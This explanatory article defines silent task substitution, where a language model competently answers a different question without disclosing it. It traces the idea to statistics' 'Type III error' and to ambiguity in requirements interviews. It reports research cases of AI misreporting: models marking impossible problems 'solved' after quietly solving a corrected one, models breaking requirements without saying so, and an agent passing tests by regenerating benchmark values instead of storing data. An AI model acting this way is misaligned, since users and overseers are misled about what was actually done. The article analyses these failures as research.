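# Silent task substitution: when a language model answers a different question from the one it was asked and does not say so

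## What silent task substitution is

Silent task substitution is a failure in which an AI language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, does a different task from the one it was given and does not say so in its reply. The model does the other task competently. It may produce a correct percentage, a program that runs without errors or a careful statistical analysis, any of which would satisfy someone who had asked for it.

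Three conditions define the failure:

1. The answered task (what the delivered work in fact does) differs from the intended task (what the person making the request wants done).
2. The work is competent, judged as an attempt at the answered task.
3. The model does not disclose the difference. Nothing in the place where the user will look shows which reading the model took or what it changed.

Researchers have not agreed on a name for silent task substitution. Recent papers call it, or something close to it, "intent hallucination", "unflagged misframing" or "task type inconsistency", terms that overlap but don't mean exactly the same thing. Statisticians have an older term for the general case, "Type III error", which means giving the right answer to the wrong question. Whether the failure also counts as misalignment is a separate question.

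### How a request becomes a task

With most older software, the user picks an operation, such as deleting a word or opening a page, and the program performs it. An instruction-following model is a language model that developers have trained further to treat text as a request to carry out, not merely as text to continue. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) points out that people now describe the outcome they want and leave the operations to the system. Its example, "Write me a TODO app", leaves open the programming language, the device and the features. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that it does not settle which of several programs the user wants, so the model has to fill in the rest.

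A language model has more to decide for itself when it works as an agent, which means carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a file system or a code runner, often with little human oversight. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) observe in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people who delegate work to an agent also give it considerable discretion. The agent interprets the request, chooses the actions and decides how to report them. If it misreads the request at the start, the mistake can affect hours of later work that the user never watches.

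Software engineers dealt with this problem long before language models existed. In their terms, a requirement is a condition that the finished work must meet, whether or not anyone has stated it, and requirements elicitation is the job of finding out, through interviews and other means, what a client needs from a system. Professional analysts also make mistakes in elicitation, sometimes because they settle on one reading of a client's words without noticing another.

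### A worked example

Suppose a manager wants to know how many departing customers gave some warning, and asks a model what share of the customers who left last year had complained. According to the records, 100 customers left, 200 complained, and 40 did both. The answer is 40 out of 100, or 40%.

The model instead reports that 20% of the customers who complained went on to leave. This is true, but it divides the 40 customers who did both by the 200 who complained, when the question called for dividing by the 100 who left. The two percentages would match only if as many customers had complained as had left. A manager who takes 20% for the answer will believe that 80 of the 100 departed customers left without complaining, but only 60 did.

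Other replies to the same question would go wrong in different ways, or not at all:

| Reply to the manager | What happened | Kind of reply |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the customers who left had complained | The model did the intended task | Correct answer |
| 20% of the customers who complained went on to leave | A true figure for another question, with no mention of the switch | Silent task substitution |
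| 40%, as the company's exit survey confirms | There is no exit survey | Hallucination |
| 38% of the customers who left had complained | Right task, but the model missed two complaints | Ordinary mistake |
| No figure, because customer records are private | The model did not do the task | Refusal |
| 20% of complainers left; the file covers only complainers, so it cannot give the share you asked for | The task changed and the manager knows it | Declared change of task |

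If the model says that it answered a different question, the manager may still be disappointed but can look for a better file or accept the other figure. The manager can also see a refusal. An ordinary mistake is harder to see, but anyone who counts the complaints again will find it.

Small changes of wording can move a reply from one row to another. If the model had written that 20% of the departed customers had complained, the sentence would have been false, and checking it against the records would have revealed the error. A bare "20%" underneath the manager's question falls between a false statement and an accurate one, because the arithmetic is correct but the manager will naturally read the number as a claim about the customers who left. Even the full, accurate sentence doesn't disclose the switch. An attentive reader might notice it, but nothing marks the sentence as an answer to a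 different question, and a reader in a hurry will see the expected words and a plausible number.

### Where the three conditions draw the line

The intended task depends on what the person wants, so a model can follow the words of a request and still answer a different task. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Applied to 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this can mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A typical model writes a program that keeps one copy, so a user who wanted both 2s removed gets working code for the wrong task.

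The closest published definition is that of an "unflagged misframing" in *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for data science agents. An unflagged misframing occurs when the request and the data allow more than one framing of the task, and the agent commits to one the user did not intend without asking which is right. In one task, the original prompt asked for a prediction of "count" in a bike-sharing dataset. The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2", and changed the prompt to ask for a prediction of "value". An agent that builds a good model of val_2 has done valid work on a task the user did not intend.

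Their definition is narrower than the three conditions because it applies only where a request can be framed in several ways. It therefore excludes the manager's question about departed customers, which can be framed in only one. In the ambiguous cases in *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser and colleagues object to the agent committing to one framing without saying so. They do not expect it to work out that val_1 was the intended column, because nobody could do so from the altered prompt.

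People also change their minds, which complicates any definition based on what they want. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, note that software users often discover what they want only by trying the software. If a manager sees the 40% and then realises that the other figure would be more useful, the model has not substituted a task. Whether a substitution occurred depends on what the person wanted when they made the request.

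The competence condition excludes work that is simply bad. When Stoisser and colleagues hid the scoring rule of a task, some agents submitted a copied baseline or a constant prediction. Those submissions were also silent, but they were hardly attempts at any task, and the benchmark counts them separately. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in records of real programming work. The researchers extracted 16,118 episodes of friction from 20,574 sessions and gave each episode one or more labels. About 27% involved a misreading of what the developer wanted, and about 18% involved faulty code. In one episode, the developer asked for pagination, meaning explicit page navigation, and the agent understood it as infinite scrolling. Infinite scrolling that works would be competent work on the wrong task, whereas page buttons that crash would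 be an ordinary mistake. The 27% doesn't measure how common silent substitution is, because the researchers counted an episode only when the developer objected in the conversation and so missed any substitution that nobody noticed.

A substitution can be clear to someone who reads the whole reply but hidden from someone who reads only its final status. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models pairs of mechanics problems, one sound and one made impossible by changing a given value or assumption. Every reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models produced 90 replies to impossible problems, and 12 of these failed to reject the problem. In 11 of the 12, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem, and still reported the original as solved. One problem described a beam resting on a bed,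 with a gauge showing that the left end had moved down by 2.84 mm, although the other data implied that this end would lift by 3.49 mm. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, disregarded the gauge reading, and marked its lift-off solution "solved".

An engineer who reads that whole reply learns what the model did, but Yang and Wang note that a program collecting only the status would receive "solved" in all 11 cases. The reply discloses the change only to users who read beyond the status, which is why the third condition specifies the place where the user will look.

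Language models also differ in how often they disclose what they have assumed or changed. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and found that most GPT and Claude models state their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models more often leave them out. When a user's requirements could not all be met, the models that tended to leave out assumptions also more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear. The paper describes a traveller who relies on public transport and books accommodation from a travel plan, then discovers that the plan, however good, assumes a car.

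### Why this is not the usual kind of hallucination

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination narrowly, as the production of "plausible falsehoods". Its opening example is a model that gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday. The paper also mentions a common broader definition, which covers any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. The manager's 20% is not a hallucination under either definition, because it is true and comes straight from the records.

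Some researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) includes "instruction inconsistency", such as when a model answers a question that the user wanted translated. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) includes replies that are factually correct but don't address the query, under the term "faithfulness hallucination". *HAD* (2025) has a category for output of a different task type from the one the user requested, but excludes deviations within the same type. The translation example would fit this category, but the manager's case probably would not, since both tasks involve calculating a percentage from the same records.

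Hao, Yu and You (2025) introduced the term "intent hallucination" in *Beyond Facts* for replies that omit or misinterpret part of a query. In one test, they asked models from 2024 to judge how well a response answered a query, given an article to check it against, but withheld one of the three texts. The models often substituted a different task, judging how well the response summarised the article. But the term also covers cases in which a model made up the missing text, which are ordinary falsehoods.

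The wide usage has some logic, since in all these cases the user gets something other than what they asked for. In practice, though, it groups together errors that need different checks. A checker finds a falsehood by comparing the reply with the world, and a substitution by comparing it with what the user wanted. A reply can pass the first check and fail the second. Hao and colleagues measured how often this happens when a question asks for a list of things that meet several conditions. Among the replies from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that missed at least one condition, between 30% and 64% were factually accurate, depending on the topic and the difficulty.

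### Verification and validation

Engineers call the two comparisons verification and validation. Verification means checking that a piece of work meets its specification, the explicit description of what it should do. Validation means checking that the specification and the finished work are what the client needs. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, phrases them as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

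A fact check is a form of verification, and in the manager's case it would confirm that 20% of complainers left, because the records show that 40 of 200 did. An automated test of the code would also pass if its author had specified the share of complainers who left. Both would miss the substitution because neither compares the answer with the manager's question.

Krentsel and colleagues set this out formally for software. An agent revises a program P until an evaluator E accepts it, given the recorded requirements R and a model M of the conditions in which the program will run:

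E(P, R, M) = pass

The expression does not include what the client actually wants, which the researchers call I, and R only approximates it. They call it a false acceptance when the evaluator accepts a program that would violate I under some relevant condition of real use. In one example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. It achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test because its program regenerated the benchmark's predictable test values on demand instead of storing them. The written requirements did not include keeping the values that clients give the store. The researchers remark that few people would think to write that down, and that they hadn't either.

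A machine-checked proof can establish that P satisfies R in every situation that M allows, which is far more than any set of tests can show, but it does not show whether R matches I. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) lists four gaps between what a client wants and what software does in use, and reaches the same conclusion. Verification against the specification can close only the gap between the specification and the program. For the gap between the client's needs and the specification, the paper relies on human approval.

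Tests can expose a substitution only if whoever wrote them understood the intended task. In the list example, a test that the output contains no repeated number passes on both readings, since neither 1, 2, 3, 4 nor 1, 3, 4 has a repeat. A test that requires exactly 1, 3, 4 would fail the program that keeps one copy, but its author must already know that the user wanted the 2 gone, so the validation happens when that person writes the test. A model that writes tests from its own reading of the request will pass them, and a second model working from the same specification has no better access to what the user meant. Lahiri writes that there is no oracle for the correctness of a specification "other than the user".

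Users may not be well placed to catch silent task substitution. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate 23 kinds of failure, and the users considered the more severe kinds harder to notice. The study did not treat silent task substitution as a separate kind, but the manager's case suggests why it would be hard to catch. The figure is plausible and the arithmetic is right, so to find the error the manager would have to ask where the 200 came from, when only 100 customers had left.

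## The error of the third kind in statistics

The term "Type III error" extends a numbering that statistics students learn early. Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug shortens colds. They start with a null hypothesis, usually that the drug makes no difference, and reject it if their results would be surprising if it were true. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which makes a useless drug look effective. A Type II error is failing to reject a false one, which makes an effective drug look useless. The significance level is the rate of Type I errors that researchers decide in advance to tolerate. *How to calculate sample size in animal and human studies* lists 5% or 1% as common choices for Type I errors and 20%, 10% or 5% for Type II errors.

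### Rival meanings of a third error

Statisticians have proposed several quite different third errors. In 1947 Florence Nightingale David joked that choosing a test to suit the sample might be one. *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population* (Mosteller, 1948) describes a test for whether one of several populations has shifted upwards from the rest. The test takes the sample containing the largest observation and counts how many of its observations exceed everything in the other samples. With five large samples of equal size from identical populations, a count of three or more would occur only about 4% of the time. If population B has shifted but the largest observation happens to come from population C, a researcher may correctly reject the hypothesis that the populations are identical but wrongly conclude that C has shifted. This is an example of Mosteller's third error, which *An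 Alternative Approach to Analyze Ipsative Data. Revisiting Experiential Learning Theory* summarises as rejecting the null hypothesis "for the wrong reason".

In 1960 the psychologist Henry Kaiser used "error of the third kind" for getting the direction of an effect wrong, a mistake that East Carolina University's *Controlling Type III Errors* explains. A drug might slightly lengthen colds but, in an unlucky sample, appear to shorten them so much that researchers reject the null hypothesis and recommend it. They are right that the drug has an effect but wrong about its direction. The mistake matters because psychologists who appear to test only whether an effect is zero usually go on to state its direction, as Replication Index's *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) points out. Hand's *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994) mentions that Schwartz and colleagues used "type III error" in 1980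 for a closely related mistake in medicine, in which a trial identifies the poorer of two treatments as the better.

The sense that fits silent task substitution comes from Kimball's *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (1957), which defines the error as "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem". The definition excludes wrong answers to wrong problems, much as the competence condition excludes work that is simply bad. No statistical test can control this error, because the client's real problem is not part of the statistical model. Researchers can, however, hold Kaiser's error to a chosen rate, for instance by basing their conclusions on a suitable confidence interval, because the model includes the true direction of the effect.

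Kimball's sense of the term spread beyond statistics. In 1968 the economist Howard Raiffa described the error as solving the wrong problem precisely, though he misremembered the statistician John Tukey as its inventor. He also jokingly proposed a fourth kind, solving the right problem too late. In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) defined the error as the probability that someone has solved the wrong problem instead of the right one. They proposed analysing it by asking how the value of a given state of affairs changes when people represent the problem differently.

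Dunn, in *Problem Structuring in Public Policy Analysis*, illustrates this wider sense with a fable from the management theorist Russell Ackoff. Tenants of an office building complained about waiting for the lifts. Engineers proposed more lifts, faster lifts or computerised control, all of which cost too much. A junior employee then suggested mirrors in the lift lobbies, and once they were installed, the waits no longer seemed long. The engineers' proposals would have shortened the wait, but the tenants' problem was boredom. Real problems are seldom this tidy, and Dunn stresses that the people involved often disagree about what the problem is.

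### Kimball's consulting cases

Kimball worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and drew his four cases mostly from his own experience. In one, an engineer studying corrosion wanted to estimate the mean and variance of particle sizes. He showed a busy statistician a list of 19 diameters and explained that his method could not measure anything below 0.7. The statistician thought the list was a sample of particles with the smallest ones missing, and gave him a paper on such samples. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage were larger than a certain diameter, which depended on how long he had waited. The 19 diameters were the points at which he had taken these measurements. He needed to analyse the percentages, which were not on the list.

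Another client, a geneticist, wanted to compare the mutations caused by gamma rays with those caused by neutrons. About 7% of the radiation in the neutron experiment was gamma rays, so he reduced the neutron doses by 7%. A young statistician fitted a line to each set of results and compared the slopes, as the geneticist had asked. But the mutation counts from the neutron experiment still included mutations caused by gamma rays. The right analysis split each original dose in that experiment into a 7% gamma part and a 93% neutron part, and fitted both experiments together.

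In Kimball's next case, a researcher telephoned a statistician friend to ask how to test whether two correlations were equal. The friend recommended a standard method for independent correlations. When they later met at a seminar, the friend learned that both correlations involved the same third variable, measured on the same observations. The correlations were therefore not independent, and the researcher needed a different test.

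The last case stretches Kimball's own definition. A geneticist asked a biometrician to test whether two markers in a virus occurred independently, and mentioned in passing a second, larger experiment in which he had counted only some of the offspring. The biometrician correctly analysed the first experiment, ignored the second and got an inconclusive result. When they later combined the two experiments, the doubt disappeared. Kimball concedes that in cases like this the statistician often gives the right answer to the right problem, though not the best answer.

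Checking the calculations would not have exposed any of these errors. The engineer checked his arithmetic after one of his figures fell far outside the range of a table in the paper, and he found nothing wrong. He discovered the real error only by going back to the statistician. The telephone error was discovered through a chance meeting, and the virus error because the client had second thoughts. Kimball infers that statisticians make many more such errors than anyone discovers, since the only known ones are those that somebody has corrected. His inference is plausible, but four cases recalled by one consultant are not enough to establish a rate.

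### Poor communication and its remedies

Kimball attributes the error to poor communication and holds both sides responsible. Clients may think the statistician knows too little about their subject to follow a full explanation. They may also have unsettled ideas, know just enough statistics to feel sure of their question, or not want to take up the statistician's time. Statisticians often fail to learn enough about the problem. They usually answer the client's question correctly, but that question may have little to do with the client's real problem. In the particle and radiation cases, Kimball puts most of the blame on the statistician, who could have caught the error by looking closely at the data or asking about the correction. In the telephone case, he faults both people because neither took the time to find out what the other was doing.

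His immediate remedy was to question clients persistently, especially about any "corrections" they had made to the data. For the longer term, he wanted to change how universities train statisticians. He considered a licence that would require a year's internship and an examination, but thought it unworkable. Letting students sit in on consultations helped only slightly, because the students said little and some clients were reluctant to talk in front of them. He preferred degree courses that place students in consulting groups in government and industry, modelled on the practice teaching that trainee teachers do.

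Stallings, in *Type IV Errors*, describes a later version of this training at a Virginia Tech statistics laboratory, where staff ask about a client's goals in non-statistical terms before discussing any method. Even there, Stallings nearly made the error. A client wanted to know whether tumours shrank differently after a treatment in mice with healthy or weak immune systems. Stallings spent a long time studying models of tumour growth before realising that the client only wanted to know whether the groups differed. They settled on simple comparisons on particular days.

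Specialists may also prefer questions that suit their own methods. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process* expresses doubt that a management consultant trained in one or two disciplines can judge objectively whether a different approach would suit the client better. Kimball suspected something similar of the young statistician in the radiation case, who was eager to apply new skills to a problem that looked like one from graduate school.

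### When the client's question is itself unclear

Even good communication cannot reveal a client's question if the client doesn't have a definite one. Hand argues that clients often don't, and that client and statistician share the job of working out what the client wants to know. He calls this work "deconstruction", meaning making a question precise enough to match it with a method.

Hand's simplest example compares the fuel efficiency of two types of car. Two cars of type 1 get 1 and 4 miles per gallon, an average of 2.5. Two cars of type 2 both get 2 miles per gallon, so type 1 looks better. But a researcher who measures gallons per mile gets 1 and 0.25 for type 1, an average of 0.625, and 0.5 for both cars of type 2, so type 2 looks better. Both calculations are correct. Hand suggests that gallons per mile is usually the more useful measure, because drivers generally want to cover a given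 distance, not see how far a gallon will take them.

A standard test can also answer a related question instead of the client's. A doctor choosing between treatments A and B wants to know which would do more for the next patient. When separate groups receive A and B, however, the Wilcoxon test, a common method for comparing two groups, concerns how a random patient on A compares with a different random patient on B. Hand shows that these two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose three patients would score 3, 5 and 1 on A, and 2, 4 and 6 respectively on B, where higher scores are better. Two of the three would do better on A, but when each A score is compared with each B score, A is higher in only three of the nine comparisons.

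A dispute in psychiatric research concerned a study of women in south-east London that Brown and Harris published in 1978. The study recorded which women developed depression over a year, which had been through a severe life event, and which had an intimate relationship with a husband or boyfriend.

| | Depressed after a severe event | Depressed without one | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
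| No intimate relationship | 24 of 76 (32%) | 2 of 62 (3%) | 28 points | 9.8 |
| Intimate relationship | 10 of 88 (11%) | 2 of 193 (1%) | 10 points | 11.0 |

Brown and Harris compared differences in risk and concluded that the two factors interact, because a severe event went with a much larger rise in depression among women without an intimate relationship. Tennant and Bebbington used the same data but compared risk ratios. They found that the risk was roughly ten times higher after a severe event in both groups, and concluded that the factors do not interact.

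Both teams calculated correctly, but Hand observes that they gave the word "interaction" two meanings without asking which one matched what they wanted to know. Since both meant to settle the same scientific question, he presumes that one of them reached a mistaken conclusion, though he does not say which. The differences are more useful than the ratios to a health service deciding where support after a crisis could prevent the most depression. If the events caused the depression, such support could prevent up to 28 cases per 100 women in one group and up to 10 in the other. The ratios are a sound analysis, but they answer the wrong question for this purpose. They are also unreliable, since each depends on only two depressed women who had not been through a severe event.

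### Why significance levels cannot reveal the error

A significance test would not have settled the dispute. Researchers who run one calculate a p-value, which is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as theirs if the null hypothesis were true:

p = P(results at least this extreme | null hypothesis)

*Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* stresses that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis. The calculation also assumes that this hypothesis is the one worth testing, because the client's purpose does not appear in the formula. Collecting more data doesn't help. With ten times as many women, both psychiatric teams would have had more precise figures, and each could have been more confident in its own conclusion.

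An article in the statistics magazine Significance quotes a remark, attributed to the statistician George Box, that distinguishes the "big approximation" of turning a problem into a statistical question from the "small approximation" of solving that question. A simple calculation shows why the big one can matter more. If q is the chance that a statistician has the right question, and e is the chance of a wrong answer when the question is right, then the chance of a usable answer is q(1 − e). The numbers below are only illustrative.

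| Change | q | e | Chance of a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.665 |
| Halve the error rate | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.683 |
| Remove all error | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Get the right question more often | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.760 |

Even perfect statistics cannot raise the result above q. Most of the difference comes from the starting values, because a 30% chance of having the wrong question leaves more room for improvement than a 5% error rate. If a team already understood its client 99% of the time, better statistics would help more. The rate e depends on the significance level, how often the null hypothesis is true, and how often the test misses real effects, so testing at the 5% level does not by itself make e 5%.

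The calculation assumes that an answer to the wrong question is worth nothing. If such an answer has an average value v, on a scale where a useless answer is worth 0 and a usable one 1, the expected value becomes q(1 − e) + (1 − q)v. v can be positive because the wrong question may be close enough to the right one for its answer to be informative, or because the client may find the answer interesting in its own right. At the starting point, a v of 0.5 raises the total from 0.665 to 0.815. But v can also be negative, because a client who mistakes the answer for the one they wanted may act on it. If the harm is as large as the benefit of a good answer, v is −1 and the total falls to 0.365. Disclosure can prevent that mistake, and so can raise v even when it doesn't raise q.

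When two questions must have the same answer, the statistician can take up either one. Hand suggests using this to help clients who cannot choose between questions. For example, a client may not know whether to compare the means or the medians of two groups. If both groups have symmetric distributions, each group's mean equals its median, so both comparisons give the same answer about whether the groups are equal. Hand warns that the assumption of symmetry has to be realistic, and that nobody should adopt it just to avoid thinking about the question.

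### Writing down the estimand

Medical statisticians now have a more formal remedy, which is to write down the estimand, the exact quantity that a study is meant to estimate, before choosing a method. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, adopted this approach for clinical trials in its 2019 guideline E9(R1). The guideline asks researchers to specify five things:

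- the treatments they are comparing
- the population of patients
- the outcome they will measure for each patient
- how they will handle "intercurrent events", such as a patient stopping treatment
- the summary figure they will use to compare the groups

A stomach ulcer trial that Hand discusses shows why the handling of intercurrent events matters. In each group, 11 patients dropped out because of side effects. Among those who stayed, 11 of 18 (61%) recovered on drug 1 and 13 of 15 (87%) on drug 2. If the dropouts count as failures, the figures are 11 of 29 (38%) and 13 of 26 (50%). Drug 2 does better either way, but counting the dropouts reduces its lead from 26 percentage points to 12.

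Counting dropouts as failures suits a doctor who wants to know how often a prescription will succeed in practice. An estimand for that question would be the difference between the two drugs in the share of all patients assigned to each who recover within four weeks without stopping because of side effects. A researcher studying how the drugs work might care more about patients who can tolerate them. Comparing only the patients who stayed on each drug could mislead that researcher, because different kinds of patient may stop taking each one.

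A drug company can still choose the wrong estimand, such as a precisely defined quantity that matters to no patient. But the definition is explicit and comes before the results, so a doctor or regulator can compare it with their own question, whereas Kimball's clients had no such definition to check.

### Tests of language models

StatQA, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether language models could choose suitable statistical methods. The researchers gave each model information about a table of data and a question, and asked it to name the relevant columns and the methods that applied. GPT-4o did best, getting about 65% right. The human participants mostly confused one type of statistical task with another, while the models more often picked methods whose conditions the data did not meet. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

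StatQA also leaves out the step that Kimball worried about. His statisticians could match a statistical question with a method, but they had not found out what their clients needed. StatQA's questions already state what the user wants to find out from the data, so a model only has to do the matching. *Ambig-DS*, the 2026 benchmark in which data science agents can end up predicting the wrong column, comes closer to testing the earlier step because its requests leave the target open.

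## How requirements analysts misread a client without noticing

Kimball's statisticians found out about their misreadings by accident. Requirements analysts, who interview clients to work out what new software must do, make the same sort of mistake. Researchers in their field have recorded and reviewed such interviews, so they can trace a misreading from the client's sentence to the moment someone notices it, if anyone does.

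### Subconscious disambiguation

Don Gause and Jerry Weinberg gave the standard example in 1989. A client asks for a way to protect a small group of people from the hostile elements of their environment. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents*, imagines the client thinking of an igloo while the analyst immediately thinks of a space station.

Berry calls the analyst's mistake subconscious disambiguation. A reader meets an ambiguous phrase and settles on the first meaning that comes to mind, without realising that the phrase has others. Writers can make a matching mistake, subconscious ambiguation. The client with an igloo in mind does not realise that the sentence could describe anything else. If both mistakes happen, neither person has any reason to ask a question.

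The shelter sentence allows such different readings mainly because of what it leaves out. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook on ambiguity, lists some of the missing details: the shelter's cost, material, size and weight, what else people will do inside it, and what the environment is like. It also gives a Bavarian castle as a possible answer.

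A client would soon object to a space station, but subtler misreadings can last much longer. The handbook takes an example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in which a system had to shut off some pumps if the water in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Because the level varied continuously, the engineers could have compared 100 metres with the mean, median, root mean square (a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values) or minimum level over the last four seconds. They assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice.

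Suppose waves swing the level between 98 and 106 metres every second. The mean is about 102 metres, which would stop the pumps. The minimum is 98, so under the engineers' reading the pumps keep running, even though the water repeatedly reaches 106. In still water all four readings would have the same effect. Berry and colleagues admit that they too assumed the minimum and saw no ambiguity, because the text before the requirement did not mention waves.

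Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) write in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* that, after such a misreading, developers tend to build a system that does not behave as its users intended, while believing that they have followed the requirements.

Kamsties and colleagues also explain why some common precautions fail. Translating requirements into a formal language, where every statement has an exact meaning, can hide ambiguity, although many experts recommend it. The translator has to pick one reading, so an unnoticed ambiguity becomes a requirement that is precise but wrong. The client's experts often cannot read the notation well enough to object. Some inspection checklists just have inspectors judge whether a requirement is ambiguous, which is little help to an inspector who has seen only one meaning.

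Lists of suspicious words and sentence structures catch some problems, but perhaps not many. In one requirements document, Kamsties found 4 ambiguities that any reader sensitive to language could have spotted, and 54 that took knowledge of the project to spot, like the one in the pump requirement.

### How a wrong reading passes the analyst's check

In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi break the process into steps. They use k for what the client wants to convey, which may be a need or a fact about the client's work, and k′ for any other meaning the analyst might take from the same words.

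1. The client expresses k in a fragment of speech.
2. The analyst gives the fragment a meaning. A meaning that the analyst can find in the words is interpretable.
3. The analyst compares this meaning with a mental picture of the project. If it fits, it is acceptable.

The picture has four parts: the goals of the system (G), the requirements that the client has stated so far (R), what the analyst knows about the client's field, or domain (D), and a rough design of the system that the analyst builds up during the interview (S). A meaning has to fit all four:

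acceptable(k) = acceptable_G(k) ∧ acceptable_R(k) ∧ acceptable_D(k) ∧ acceptable_S(k)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a clash with any part of the picture is enough to stop the analyst. One client said that people would not get a fine for failing to recycle something the municipality had not marked as recyclable. As far as the analyst knew, nobody got fines for recycling mistakes, so the remark did not fit D. He asked about it and learned that the client's municipality did fine residents.

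If a meaning is both interpretable and acceptable, the researchers call it accessible, which is their term for successful understanding:

accessible(k) = interpretable(k) ∧ acceptable(k)

They can then define ambiguity, using ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or". Without the subscripts that identify the speaker, the listener and the fragment, the definition is:

ambiguous = articulated(k) ∧ ¬articulated(k′) ∧ (¬accessible(k) ∨ interpretable(k′))

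The client expressed only k, but the analyst either failed to reach k or could read the words as k′. This definition covers six situations. In the table, "acceptable" implies "interpretable", because an analyst must find a meaning before accepting it.

| Situation | Notation | Example | What the analyst notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation unclarity | ¬interpretable(k), ¬interpretable(k′) | An art historian mentions the "connoisseurship method", which the analyst has never heard of | No meaning comes to mind |
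| Acceptance unclarity | interpretable(k), ¬acceptable(k), ¬interpretable(k′) | A client who wants to know how long his bus will take also wants to know where it is | The meaning is clear but seems pointless |
| Multiple understanding | acceptable(k), acceptable(k′) | A client wants information on "specific areas", which could be places or topics | Two meanings fit |
| Detected incorrect disambiguation | ¬acceptable(k), interpretable(k′), ¬acceptable(k′) | A client wants players of a fitness game to choose a character to "create"; the analyst thinks of picking one at the start, but she means that training gradually shapes it | A meaning comes to mind but does not fit |
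| Correct disambiguation | acceptable(k), interpretable(k′), ¬acceptable(k′) | Someone goes to the bank to open an account, and nobody thinks of a river | Nothing |
| Undetected incorrect disambiguation | ¬acceptable(k), interpretable(k′), acceptable(k′) | A client wants a baby swing that can "change" | Nothing |

The last row is the most harmful form of subconscious disambiguation. A wrong meaning k′ comes to mind instead of k, it fits everything the analyst believes about the project, and the analyst continues the interview. Correct disambiguation feels exactly the same to the analyst, because in both cases one meaning fits and no question arises.

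The check fails because it compares the analyst's interpretation with the analyst's own understanding of the project. That understanding includes the client's intention only where the analyst has already grasped it. Krentsel and colleagues' formula for automated software testing has the same gap, since the evaluator has access to the recorded requirements but not to what the client wants.

In the swing case, the analyst never thought of the client's real meaning, and he would probably have accepted it at once if he had. The notation ¬acceptable(k) in the last row can misleadingly suggest that he considered it and rejected it.

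### The baby swing

The client wanted an automatic swing for her daughter. She told the analyst, "I want something that can change", and explained that the child relaxed when she felt some novelty in the movement. The analyst took this to mean that the swing should vary its frequency, and he did not ask for clarification. His reading was sensible, since a swing that speeds up and slows down does offer novelty.

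Later they discussed how a parent would operate the swing. The client said that the user could choose different sequences of movement, "three in this direction, two in this direction". This did not fit the requirement as the analyst had understood it (in the researchers' terms, it failed the test acceptable_R). Further discussion showed that she wanted changes of direction, not of frequency.

A similar contradiction exposed a misreading about windscreen wipers. A driver said it would be nice to have "voice control or tap control", and the analyst imagined the driver tapping with a hand. The driver then said he did not want to use his hands. He had used "tap control" to mean making a tapping sound with his voice.

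Both corrections came about because the client happened to say something else that clashed with the wrong reading, not because of a closer look at the original sentence. If the conversation about the swing had ended before they reached the controls, the analyst could have written a clear requirement for variable speed, and an engineer could have built a good swing that met it. The client would have discovered that it wasn't what she meant only when she used it.

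Analysts are more likely to discover a misreading if they summarise what the client has just said. Ferrari and colleagues report that some misreadings came to light this way, because the summary gave the client a chance to object.

### Tacit knowledge

Contradictions are rare when clients leave things unsaid. Requirements engineers use "tacit knowledge" to mean relevant knowledge that a client has but does not pass on, for whatever reason. The art historian, for example, wanted software to help attribute paintings to artists. He knew that many of the pictures he needed existed only on paper, but he did not think this mattered to the system. The analyst found out by asking which digital format the pictures were in, and the historian replied that there was no digital archive.

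An undetected misreading can turn something the client said into tacit knowledge. The mother believed she had told the analyst what kind of change she wanted, and the analyst believed he had understood her. Neither had a reason to discuss it further, so her actual wish stayed as hidden as if she had never mentioned it.

A misunderstanding that the analyst notices has almost the opposite effect. When the client with the bus application asked to see the bus's position as well as the waiting time, the analyst could not see why and said so. The client then explained a goal nobody had mentioned before: he wanted to know whether traffic was causing the delay, so that he could take another form of transport by a different street. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in an interview is often a resource, because the question it prompts can reveal more than the meaning of a phrase. By their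 reckoning, only 9% of the ambiguities in interviews with computer scientists, and 4% in those with experts from other fields, produced no new knowledge.

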